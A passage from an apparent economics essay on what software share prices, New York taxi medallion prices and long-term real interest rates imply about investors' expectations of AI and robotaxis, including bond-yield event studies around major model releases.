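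This pattern could reflect either a new threat or the end of an old enthusiasm, because both lower the price relative to next year's profit. But it helps explain why the fall was so large. A share that sells for 40 times its yearly profit is priced as if the discount rate minus growth were 2.5 per cent. If that figure rises by 1.1 percentage points, the share loses about 30 per cent of its value. The same rise takes only 18 per cent off a share that sells for 20 times its yearly profit.

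Software shares have also fallen steeply without any threat from AI. Tunguz recalls that on 5 February 2016 LinkedIn's shares fell 43 per cent and Tableau's 49 per cent, after LinkedIn forecast slower growth than analysts expected and Tableau's growth slowed. Nobody doubted that companies would keep buying software, and the sector began to recover within weeks. ServiceNow's fall in January 2026 was partly similar, in that its growth was steady but Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that steady growth was unlikely to change investors' minds.

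By early 2026, investors had become less willing to pay for software shares in particular, most likely because they feared AI. A general rise in discount rates does not explain this, because it would have hurt other shares too. Edwards (2026) reports in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull market* that the S&P 500 was just below its record high on 10 February. Energy, materials, industrial and consumer-goods shares had all gained at least 10 per cent since late October.

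Falling prices led to more selling. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that the decline "self-perpetuates". By 5 February short positions had reached 19 per cent of the software fund's shares, close to the highest ever, so some of the buying in April's record week may have come from short sellers closing their positions.

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, argued that investors were marking down big technology companies because their spending on AI might earn poor returns, and software companies because AI would be powerful enough to replace them. Arya thought these prices were contradictory, and Dubach agrees that both fears cannot be true. But both could be true if AI were good enough to eliminate most of the software industry's profit and competition made it so cheap that its suppliers earned little. Customers would then keep the gain, as rail passengers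 did in the 1840s.

### Results that would separate the explanations

Contract renewals by existing customers, including the number of users and the price, are a better test than quarterly profits, which could keep rising for years under any of the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the next few years.

| Company result | AI will take much of the income | AI will hurt some companies and spare others | Shares were simply too expensive |
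|---|---|---|---|
| Paid users at existing customers | Fall at most companies | Fall at some and hold steady at others | Hold steady |
| Prices when contracts are renewed | Fall as cheaper rivals appear | Fall where customers can easily switch | Change little |
| Slowest growth | Where AI agents can do the users' work | At companies that charge per user and own little data | At companies with the highest earlier valuations |

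Salesforce is worth watching because investors marked its shares down heavily and much of its income comes from fees per user. So far there is little sign that customers are leaving. In August its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said attrition was near its lowest level ever. In December Salesforce (2026) reported that revenue already under contract for the next twelve months was 14 per cent higher than a year earlier.

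Some of that growth came from buying Informatica, without which Salesforce's quarterly revenue would have grown by about 9 per cent instead of 13. The acquisition also added about four percentage points to the growth in contracted revenue, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The company expects that growth to slow to about 10 per cent next quarter, when Informatica will be in both years' figures. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from the accounting, and the underlying business seems to be growing at nearly the same pace.

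Earnings per share are especially misleading here. Salesforce's rose 13 per cent even though its net income fell, because it had borrowed heavily to buy back 14 per cent of its shares.

The growth rate that a share price implies also depends on which measure of earnings is used. On 2 December Salesforce was selling for about 11 times its forecast adjusted earnings for the year, which exclude some costs. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that price would be fair if earnings grew by only about 1 per cent a year from then on. The ratio was nearly 20 on the latest quarter's official earnings, which include those costs, and this is consistent with growth of about 5 per cent a year. The adjusted figure suggests that investors expected AI or something else to stop the company's growth almost completely, but the official one suggests they expected a fairly ordinary slowdown.

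Contract renewals will provide better evidence, but slowly, because many business customers sign for a year or more. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Sunil that the real test may come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

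## Taxi medallions as a forecast of driverless cars

Driverless taxis, known as robotaxis, are now a second threat to New York's taxi medallions. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, counted ten other American cities where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating them by June 2026. AutoMarketplace (2025), in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, reported that medallions rose from $90,000 to $115,000 in the year to October 2025. During that year, the city gave Waymo its first permit to test cars there. If medallion buyers had expected robotaxis to take their passengers soon, prices should have fallen.

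### Cash prices, financed prices and official records

AutoMarketplace, a newsletter about the taxi trade, gets some of its prices by asking people in the business. The city's own records show a smaller rise. The 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Marblegate Capital Corporation, a listed company that owns medallions and lends against them, gives an average transfer price of $106,860 for 2025, only 2 per cent more than in 2024. The median rose 11 per cent, from $95,000 to $105,000. These figures exclude foreclosures and estate sales, and they compare whole calendar years, which would hide part of a rise that was still under way.

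Recorded prices in 2025 ranged from $81,667 to $175,000, although medallions are now interchangeable. Differences in financing probably explain much of the spread. AutoMarketplace, in *Marblegate to Open More Taxi Clubhouses as Septuagint Becomes Signal Taxi*, put the cash price at about $115,000 in August 2025, but found that financed deals often assumed $130,000 to $175,000. A buyer will accept a higher price if the loan has a low interest rate. If a seller lends a driver the full $150,000 price for 25 years at 7.3 per cent, but an investor would want 10 per cent on such a risky loan, the driver's payments are worth only about $120,000 in cash.

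The Taxi and Limousine Commission does not publish an official medallion value. citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025) transcribes a council hearing at which David Do, then the commission's chair, said that it tracked transfers but not values, and gave a range of $90,000 to $200,000. In October 2023 the commission told the council that medallions were selling for $200,000. If that was a cash price, medallions lost more than half their value over the following year, and the rise in 2025 recovered only a small part of the loss.

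The latest full-year figures are for 2025, but Marblegate's shares are an indirect guide to 2026. They closed at $2.15 on 17 April, according to Stock Analysis' *Marblegate Capital Corporation (MGTE)*. By 21 October they were at $0.85, which valued the company at $62.8 million, according to Equibles' *MGTE · Marblegate Capital Corp · Financials*. Marblegate had also borrowed about $49 million. Even if its loans, cabs and cash were worth nothing, its market value and debt together would imply a value of less than $60,000 for each medallion it owned.

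That is a poor estimate of what a medallion would sell for. Only 5,294 Marblegate shares, worth about $4,500, traded on 21 October, and the firm that manages the company controlled 89 per cent of the shares at the end of 2025. Marblegate had also made an operating loss over the previous twelve months. The fall in its share price is even weaker evidence about robotaxis, because it came after New York had stopped Waymo's tests.

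### Why medallion prices may have risen

The simplest explanation is that taxis have more passengers. Yellow taxis made 20 per cent more trips in August 2025 than a year earlier, according to *NYC TLC Market Update* (AutoMarketplace, 2025), and 15.5 per cent more in October, according to *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025). Uber and Lyft trips in other cars grew by 0.7 per cent in August and 6.4 per cent in October.

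AutoMarketplace attributes the growth in taxi trips partly to cabs returning to service and partly to passengers booking yellow taxis through Uber's app or Curb, a taxi app. Some of the income that supports medallion prices therefore now comes through Uber, and it could fall quickly if Uber could send those passengers robotaxis instead.

If the income from each medallion had risen by 28 per cent, that alone would explain a rise in the medallion price from $90,000 to $115,000, with no change in what buyers expected of robotaxis. Income per medallion probably rose by less than that, because extra cabs made some of the extra trips.

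It is also surprising that medallions earn much rent. In late 2025, 2,971 of them, more than one in five, were in storage, and with that many idle, the cap should have little effect. However, stored medallions must return on wheelchair-accessible vehicles until half of all authorised medallions are on such vehicles, according to AutoMarketplace. These vehicles cost more than ordinary cars, which gives cabs already on the road some protection from returning competitors. The City of New York offsets part of the cost with grants of up to $30,000 per vehicle.

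Debt relief has probably helped too, by reducing forced sales. New York City says its main relief programme, which cut eligible loans to $170,000 or less, has led lenders to forgive more than $472 million since March 2021. Marblegate foreclosed on 66 medallions in 2025, down from 254 in 2024. But about 29 per cent of its loans under the programme were still delinquent at the end of 2025. A fund the city set up was covering the missed payments, and its balance had fallen from $37 million to $30.2 million in a year.

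New lending came too late to explain the rise. SFNet's *Marblegate Capital Corporation Closes on $137 Million in Financings* (2026) announced loans that Marblegate signed in the last two days of 2025. The lenders also took little direct risk on medallion prices. The larger loan, of up to $120 million, is secured on debts that the city's fund supports, and Marblegate had drawn only $25 million of it by the end of the year. The other $17.2 million is secured on taxis but not on their medallions.

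### Marblegate's 2,147 medallions

Marblegate owned 2,104 medallions in the middle of 2025 and 2,147 at the end of the year, or about 16 per cent of the city's total. Most of its medallions came from borrowers who had defaulted. It bought none between February 2020 and December 2025, so its buying did not push up the price during that period.

Marblegate may have supported the price of medallions by not selling its own. If it had put even a few hundred on the market, it would probably have struggled to find buyers at $115,000. It plans to sell them to drivers eventually, with loans, which could add to the supply.

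Marblegate values the medallions it owns at about $167,000 each in its accounts, and those securing defaulted loans at $175,000. At the average recorded price of $106,860, the medallions it owns would be worth about $130 million less than its balance sheet shows. The company bases its $175,000 estimate partly on its own recent sales and partly on the $170,000 that the city's programme supports, so the estimate depends on city policy as well as on what buyers will pay in cash.

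The annual report treats driverless cars as the most important long-term competitive issue for medallions. It warns that robotaxis could offer much lower fares and reduce medallion values. But it also says medallions could become more valuable under a proposed city law that would require driverless cars run by ride-hailing companies to hold one.

### New York's dispute over robotaxis

From August 2025 to March 2026, Waymo tested eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a specialist behind the wheel. The urban policy journal Vital City reports that the city's transport department recorded no collisions.

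In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing a small number of commercial robotaxis in the state outside New York City, according to The Independent's *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City*. She withdrew the plan a month later, after taxi and transport unions lobbied against it. Her spokesperson said it lacked support, including in the legislature, according to Clubic's *New York va-t-elle autoriser les robotaxis Waymo dans ses rues ?*.

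Waymo's city permits expired on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration did not renew them. Mamdani had joined taxi drivers in a hunger strike for debt relief in 2021. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* quotes him as saying that Waymo would find a city government committed to its workers, including taxi drivers. AutoMarketplace reported that he also appointed a new head of the taxi commission backed by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. By June, people were driving Waymo's eight cars around Manhattan without passengers to collect mapping data.

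Meanwhile, the evidence for the technology improved. In July, researchers at Hunter College claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, but they retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. Their revised version found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer crashes causing injury and 87 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Even so, in September the city was still divided over whether to let robotaxis in.

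Congress could take part of the decision away from New York. The SELF DRIVE Act would let companies run driverless cars over state and local objections once they had filed the required safety documents. A House committee voted to advance the bill, but it stalled in February and still had not moved by the summer, when its sponsors hoped to attach it to a larger transport bill. In Vital City's view, courts would have to decide whether the law limited the taxi commission's licensing powers.

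Even if robotaxis were permitted, they would not arrive everywhere at once. New York's taxis and for-hire cars make about 856,000 trips a day, or 6 million a week, while Waymo provides about 500,000 a week in the whole country. To provide half of New York's trips, Waymo would need about six times its current national total.

This history helps explain the 2025 rise, though the events of 2026 cannot have caused it. A permit for eight cars with people behind the wheel was only a small step towards taking taxi passengers. AutoMarketplace put the cash price at $115,000 both in August, when the permit was issued, and in October, so the permit had no obvious effect. With so few sales, though, a modest fall would have been hard to see.

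### Solving the price for an arrival rate

Solving the earlier formula, V = D/(k + h), for the arrival rate gives

h = D/V − k

If a medallion earns its owner $15,000 a year, roughly the post-Uber rent used earlier, then at a price of $115,000 the income is 13 per cent of the price. If k, the discount rate minus growth, is 6 per cent, the implied arrival rate is 7 per cent a year, an average wait of about 14 years. But medallions are hard to sell, and buyers may want an extra return for that. If they want 5 points more, the implied arrival rate falls to 2 per cent a year, an average wait of 50 years.

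The restructured loans provide a rough check on the income from a medallion. An owner who owes $170,000 at 7.3 per cent over 25 years pays about $14,800 a year. Most of Marblegate's borrowers under the programme were keeping up with their payments, but owner-drivers also use what they earn from driving, so the medallion alone could bring in well under $15,000 a year.

Marblegate's taxi fleet suggests a lower figure. Between April and December 2025 it collected $21.3 million from drivers who leased cabs. The fleet grew from 491 vehicles in June to 799 in December, so drivers paid roughly $50,000 a year per cab. That payment also covers the vehicle, insurance and repairs. The fleet business cost $24.0 million to run in 2025, more than it collected in leases. Without the $6.2 million in fees for an outside operator, about $3.5 million would have been left, or very roughly $8,000 a year per cab.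 Costs are unusually high while a fleet is expanding quickly, so a fleet of stable size might earn more.

The table compares both estimates with 2013, using the median price of an independent medallion and the earlier rough estimate of its income.

| Year and assumed income | Price | Income as a share of price | Arrival rate if k is 6% | Arrival rate if k is 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, $8,000 | $115,000 | 7.0% | 1.0% | −4.0% |
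| 2025, $15,000 | $115,000 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 2013, $30,000 | $925,000 | 3.2% | −2.8% | −7.8% |

A negative arrival rate makes no sense as a probability, so the assumed income or discount rate is wrong, buyers expected the income to grow, or they overpaid. In 2013, buyers who wanted a 6 per cent return and expected 4 per cent growth would have had a k of 2 per cent, and the price would imply an arrival rate of 1.2 per cent. The 2013 price is therefore compatible with some fear of disruption if buyers were optimistic enough about fares.

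The result also depends on how much income the robotaxis would take. Suppose buyers in 2025 expected them to take half of the $15,000. With k at 6 per cent, the remaining $7,500 a year would be worth $125,000, which is more than the medallion cost, so no arrival rate fits the price. With k at 11 per cent, the implied arrival rate is 5 per cent a year.

A low price relative to income could also reflect threats other than robotaxis. At $115,000, a medallion costs between seven and eight times its assumed income of $15,000. Toronto's taxi licences had fallen to a similar multiple of their lease payments by 2018, when the obvious threat was Uber.

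### If every robotaxi needed a medallion

The formula also assumes that robotaxis would make medallions worthless, but the law could instead raise their value. A bill from council member Gale Brewer would require robotaxis to have something close to a medallion. Vital City supports the idea and suggests that the city issue no new medallions, so that Waymo would have to buy or lease them from existing holders.

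Suppose buyers want an 11 per cent return and think robotaxis have a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year. They think a medallion is equally likely to be worth nothing or about $206,000 once robotaxis arrive. If it earns $15,000 a year until then, they should pay $115,000, the same price as in the earlier example with a 2 per cent arrival rate and no chance of a gain. Observers therefore cannot tell from the price alone whether buyers expect robotaxis in five years on average or in fifty.

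A value of $206,000 is plausible. An 11 per cent return on it would require a rent of about $440 a week. TLC's *License Pause Report* (2026) gives the median gross earnings of drivers for the large ride-hailing apps as $1,100 to $1,400 a week. A company that no longer had to pay a driver could afford the rent, unless its cars and their support staff cost much more than ordinary taxis. Some people in the trade have considered medallions becoming licences for driverless cars, and AutoMarketplace asked a medallion owner about it in *The Real Economics of an NYC Taxi*.

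Marblegate describes a version of the law that would also require a human driver in every vehicle the taxi commission licenses. A company that still had to pay a driver would have little reason to buy a medallion for a robotaxi, so this version would protect medallions by keeping robotaxis out. Brewer's approach could instead let robotaxis in and pay medallion owners.

Licences for app-based cars show how quickly a rule can change a price without any change in technology. The city capped their number in 2018 but exempted electric cars until 2021. Chauffeur Driven's *In Depth with Daus* reports that the asking price for a licence rose from about $9,000 in June 2021 to about $20,000 six months later, climbing especially steeply after the exemption ended.

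A New York medallion's price mainly reflects expected taxi income and local permission to operate. Robotaxis affect the price only through those two factors, and good news about the technology could raise or lower it. The price is therefore a poor guide to when driverless cars will become common elsewhere.

A city with both robotaxis and freely traded taxi licences would provide a better test, but reliable prices from such a city are hard to find. Chicago offers a weaker comparison. Marblegate marked down its Chicago medallion loans by $5.1 million in 2025, mainly because medallions there were selling for less. Yet a bill to allow robotaxis in Illinois had failed after a union opposed it, according to Clubic. Medallion prices moved in opposite directions in New York and Chicago, although neither city had commercial robotaxis. The reasons were most likely local, such as New York's debt relief.

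### Jon Gray's warning about AI

Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, has used the earlier collapse in medallion prices to warn investors about AI. AutoMarketplace reports that in a 2025 presentation he described an asset that gained about 10 per cent a year for 66 years and then lost more than 80 per cent in a few years. He suggested that AI could similarly disrupt many companies and industries.

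Gray is right that a long record of good returns does not make an asset safe, because high returns may compensate investors for the risk of a collapse. The comparison with medallions works best for businesses whose income depends on a barrier that AI might get around, such as the cost of writing software.

But the 80 per cent fall in medallion prices overstates the technology's effect, because part of the fall probably corrected earlier overpayment. A company can also respond to a new technology in ways that a medallion owner cannot, for example by using AI to cut its costs.

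Medallions also trade much less often than shares, so shareholders can see trouble earlier, as they did in the software sell-off of early 2026. Gray's warning applies more strongly to private companies bought with borrowed money. Their owners may go years without seeing a market price, and a fall in income can leave them unable to repay their loans, as happened to many taxi drivers.

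## What interest rates say about expected AI-driven change

Interest rates depend on how much people want money now instead of later. This is a broader influence than New York's taxi rules, which affect the price of a medallion, or a software company's ability to keep its customers, which affects its share price. If people expected AI to make almost everybody rich, or to kill everybody, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that long-term real interest rates are a better sign than share prices of when investors expect transformative AI.

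A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. Since 1997 the US government has sold bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return if the buyer holds the bond until it matures, is therefore close to a real interest rate. When investors bid up the price of a bond, its yield falls, because the promised payments stay the same.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

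*What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* starts from a simple argument for using share prices. If there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, shares in the leading AI companies should be very attractive, because the company that builds it could earn a large fraction of world output. If those shares are cheap relative to that prospect, investors presumably do not believe in it.

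Chow and colleagues reply that a company that built powerful AI might not keep the profit. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise any such company. AI could then raise total income enormously without raising the profits of listed companies. The company might also be private, in which case no share index would include it. Fears of extinction and hopes of abundance could also cancel out in share prices, whereas both should raise interest rates.

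Faster growth can lower share prices. Suppose a company's dividend grows by 1 per cent a year and investors discount it at 3 per cent, so the shares sell for 50 times the dividend. AI then raises growth throughout the economy, including the dividend's, to 3 per cent, and the discount rate rises to 7 per cent. The shares are now worth 25 times the dividend, half their earlier price, even though the dividend is expected to grow three times as fast.

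This happens whenever the discount rate rises by more than growth does. Macroeconomists usually assume it would, while economists who study asset prices usually assume the opposite.

### The rule linking growth, extinction and interest

Someone who lends a dollar for a year gives up a dollar of spending today. Three things make a dollar next year less attractive. People are impatient, so they discount next year's enjoyment at a yearly rate ρ. Everyone might die, with yearly probability δ. And if people expect to be richer next year, they expect an extra dollar to matter less to them then.

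Lenders who expect to consume more in the future value an extra dollar less then than now. How much less depends on γ, their aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 2, consuming 1 per cent more makes an extra dollar about 2 per cent less valuable. Lenders who expect their consumption to grow by g per cent a year therefore want γ × g per cent in extra interest.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose γ is 2, and next year's consumption will either rise by 10.5 per cent or fall by 9.5 per cent. An extra dollar will be worth about 82 cents in the good case and $1.22 in the bad one, so it is worth $1.02 on average. People save more to protect themselves against the bad case, and they accept about 2 percentage points less interest. With v for the variance of growth, the full rule is

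r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Chow and colleagues work out a case in which γ is 1 and impatience is 1 per cent a year. With 1 per cent growth and no uncertainty or extinction risk, the real interest rate is 2 per cent, not far from actual rates in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, their threshold for transformative AI that serves human purposes, the rate would be 31 per cent.

The rule works only if an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept two exceptions. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. And if people care only about how much they have compared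 with others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise interest rates, but faster growth would not.

### Growth forecasts and real rates across countries

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used a survey of professional forecasters that covers 89 countries. They compared forecasts of growth over the next ten years with ten-year real interest rates, after subtracting each government's estimated default risk. When forecast growth rose by 1 percentage point, the real rate typically rose by about half a point. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data and the period.

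They also found that high real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

The survey results are good evidence that growth forecasts affect interest rates, but those forecasts explain at most 10 per cent of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues left out cases in which forecast growth jumped by more than half a point between surveys, because rates are hard to measure in volatile times. Including those cases made little difference to the direction of the result. Still, applying the result to AI means extrapolating from small changes in forecasts to a jump of 29 points.

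In early 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They leaned towards the first explanation because financial markets are usually good at combining information, but they called their argument only one of several models a forecaster should consider.

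### How much a rate of 2.75 per cent can rule out

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought investors were not predicting 30 per cent growth with strong confidence.

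The words "strong confidence" matter. The table applies Chow and colleagues' numbers to a 30-year bond, assuming that investors expect growth of 1 per cent a year unless transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, bringing either 30 per cent growth or extinction.

| Chance that it arrives | 30-year real rate if it brings 30% growth | 30-year real rate if it brings extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
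| 10% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 21.3% | No rate is high enough |

A 10 per cent chance of either 30 per cent annual growth or extinction adds less than half a percentage point to a 30-year bond's yield. After twenty years of such growth, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them, just as it would be after extinction. The bond is therefore nearly worthless in one future out of ten, which lowers its price today by about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the yield by only about 0.35 points a year.

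Average expected growth overstates how much a possible transformation would raise interest rates. With a 10 per cent chance of transformation, growth over the 30 years averages 2.9 per cent, which on its own would put the interest rate at 3.9 per cent. Uncertainty cancels most of the rise, because savers still have to provide for the 90 per cent chance that no transformation happens.

A rate of 2.75 per cent is strong evidence that bond investors did not think transformative AI within ten years was nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they thought it unlikely. If the rate would otherwise have been 2 per cent, they could have given transformative AI a one-in-five chance.

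However, nobody knows what the rate would otherwise have been, and there were many other reasons for it to rise. Halperin mentioned central banks' efforts to bring down inflation and heavy borrowing by companies building data centres, such as a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Axios' *Why the U.S. Treasury market is like a rom-com* (2026) reported that the energy shock from the Iran war had helped push up yields on US government bonds. PIMCO, an asset manager, attributed the rise in yields after late February mostly to changed expectations of policy.

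Public debt is another possible cause. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that investors used to accept lower yields on Treasuries because the bonds were so safe and easy to sell, but that this advantage has shrunk. In Lustig's account, investors now sell Treasuries on bad news about the government's finances, so yields can rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

Even without these complications, a moderate acceleration in economic growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Halperin gave the example of 5 per cent growth, which he said would be astounding.

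### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Changes in bond yields around the dates of AI news are easier to interpret than the level of yields, because most other influences should average out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. These four companies most often had models near the top of a public ranking based on users' preferences.

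Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model's release. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outside testers sometimes had the models early. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. If few investors had advance information in other cases, part of the early decline must have another cause.

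Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases into good and bad news about AI progress. They used the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, of when the first general AI system will be announced. The forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases, and yields fell mainly around these. It moved further away around the other 13, when yields changed little.

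Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so the researchers ran three tests of how easily chance could have produced this pattern. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. In the second, they kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025. In the third, they ranked the releases by how much the Metaculus forecast changed and by how much yields changed, and compared the two rankings.

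Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values are adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates, faster releases | 0.007 | 0.040 |
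| Shifted yields, faster releases | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Random dates, slower releases | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, slower releases | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Comparison of rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for faster releases. It is weaker for the longer window that Andrews and Farboodi prefer, partly because more unrelated news falls within that window. The decline is therefore better established than its duration.

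A few unusual events do not explain the result. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. Yet yields fell around faster releases even when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, though some of those results were no longer statistically significant. The decline also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

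Bond prices imply real rates for lending that starts ten years in the future, when AI might have had time to change the economy. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around releases than at other times. With γ at 2, the rule implies that expected yearly consumption growth fell by 0.049 points, since 2 × 0.049 is 0.098. If growth expectations did not change, the fall in rates instead implies that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points.

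### Why yields might fall on good news

Under the rule, faster AI progress should raise interest rates, but yields fell around AI releases, especially when forecasters thought progress had sped up. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted the abstract of an earlier version of the study and answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise the releases should not affect government bonds.

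Taken literally, these figures are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to 1.47 percentage points a year, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. It must then have started at 2.93 per cent or more, which implies at least a 59 per cent chance over 30 years. Bond investors are unlikely to have believed this in late 2022, when the ten-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent.

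Multiplying by 30 probably exaggerates the total. Sixteen of the release dates were in 2025, so their windows overlap, and a simple average counts the same fall in yields several times. Even a third of that total would be a large change in expectations. Other news must have outweighed these declines, since the 30-year real rate in March 2026 was the highest in at least 20 years.

Long-term Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS around the releases, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation. If money became worthless, ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would both become worthless, so a change in that probability should not affect their relative price. Investors may have been expecting lower inflation.

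Greater uncertainty about growth could have lowered interest rates by making people save more. Rates for lending in the distant future should then have fallen furthest, because errors in expected growth compound over time. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern and concluded that uncertainty played little part. PIMCO gives it a bigger role, estimating that about half the decline in rates came from a fall in the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. That suggests investors came to value the safety of those bonds more. The two results depend on different models, and neither measures uncertainty directly.

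Another possibility is that holders of safe bonds do not expect to share in the gains from AI. Suppose AI raises growth to 11 per cent, but all the extra income goes to shareholders and everyone else's consumption stays flat. With impatience at 1 per cent and γ at 1, people without shares would still lend at 1 per cent. If they also feared losing their jobs, they would accept a lower rate. In a 2026 model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

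The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic version, in which interest rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth, so if AI makes them richer, they have more money to lend and rates fall.

Both explanations imply that shareholders gain from good news about AI. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the releases. The gains may have gone to shares more sensitive to AI, as an earlier study of 29 releases found, or to the owners of private AI companies. Without better evidence that investors became richer, both explanations remain only possibilities.

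Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors would worry less about whether the government can pay its debts and would accept a lower yield. This would also explain why the rule fails, since the rule applies only to risk-free loans.

If investors thought default had become less likely, however, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that. Corporate bond yields also fell around the faster releases. The theory would fit better if investors mainly feared that the government would let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. If that fear eased, yields would fall more on ordinary Treasuries than on TIPS, as happened at long maturities, but this would not explain why TIPS yields fell too.

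None of these explanations accounts for the small response to slower releases, since bad news should have raised yields if good news lowered them. But the slower releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI would exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. Almost all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95 per cent afterwards and had little room to rise.

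### The opposite result for open-weight models

The four companies in the main study kept their leading models closed, so customers could use but not download them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The sample contained 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

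Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than before it. After an open release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. The average effect across all releases was close to zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain and is not statistically distinguishable from zero in some of Björkegren's checks.

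This is a problem for any explanation based only on how fast AI is improving, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models tend to be less capable, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best model of the time explained the difference. Whether an open model came from a Chinese company didn't matter either.

Differences in who gets the gains could explain both results. A better closed model may mostly enrich its owner and raise the savings of wealthy shareholders. A better open model lets many companies build their own products. That could spread the income more widely and lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren suggests several mechanisms of this kind but does not choose between them.

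The difference could also be a coincidence. Each group has only about two dozen releases, and many of the windows overlap, so the two kinds of release may have happened to come when yields were moving differently for other reasons. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

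### Whether investors would act on their beliefs

Low interest rates might mean only that few bond investors have thought about transformative AI. A pension fund's bond manager earns a bonus for beating other managers this year, and so has little reason to consider whether AI could make pensions unnecessary. People who run AI companies seem to expect high growth, though with great uncertainty. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter infer this from large technology companies' spending on AI, in a 2026 study cited by Andrews and Farboodi.

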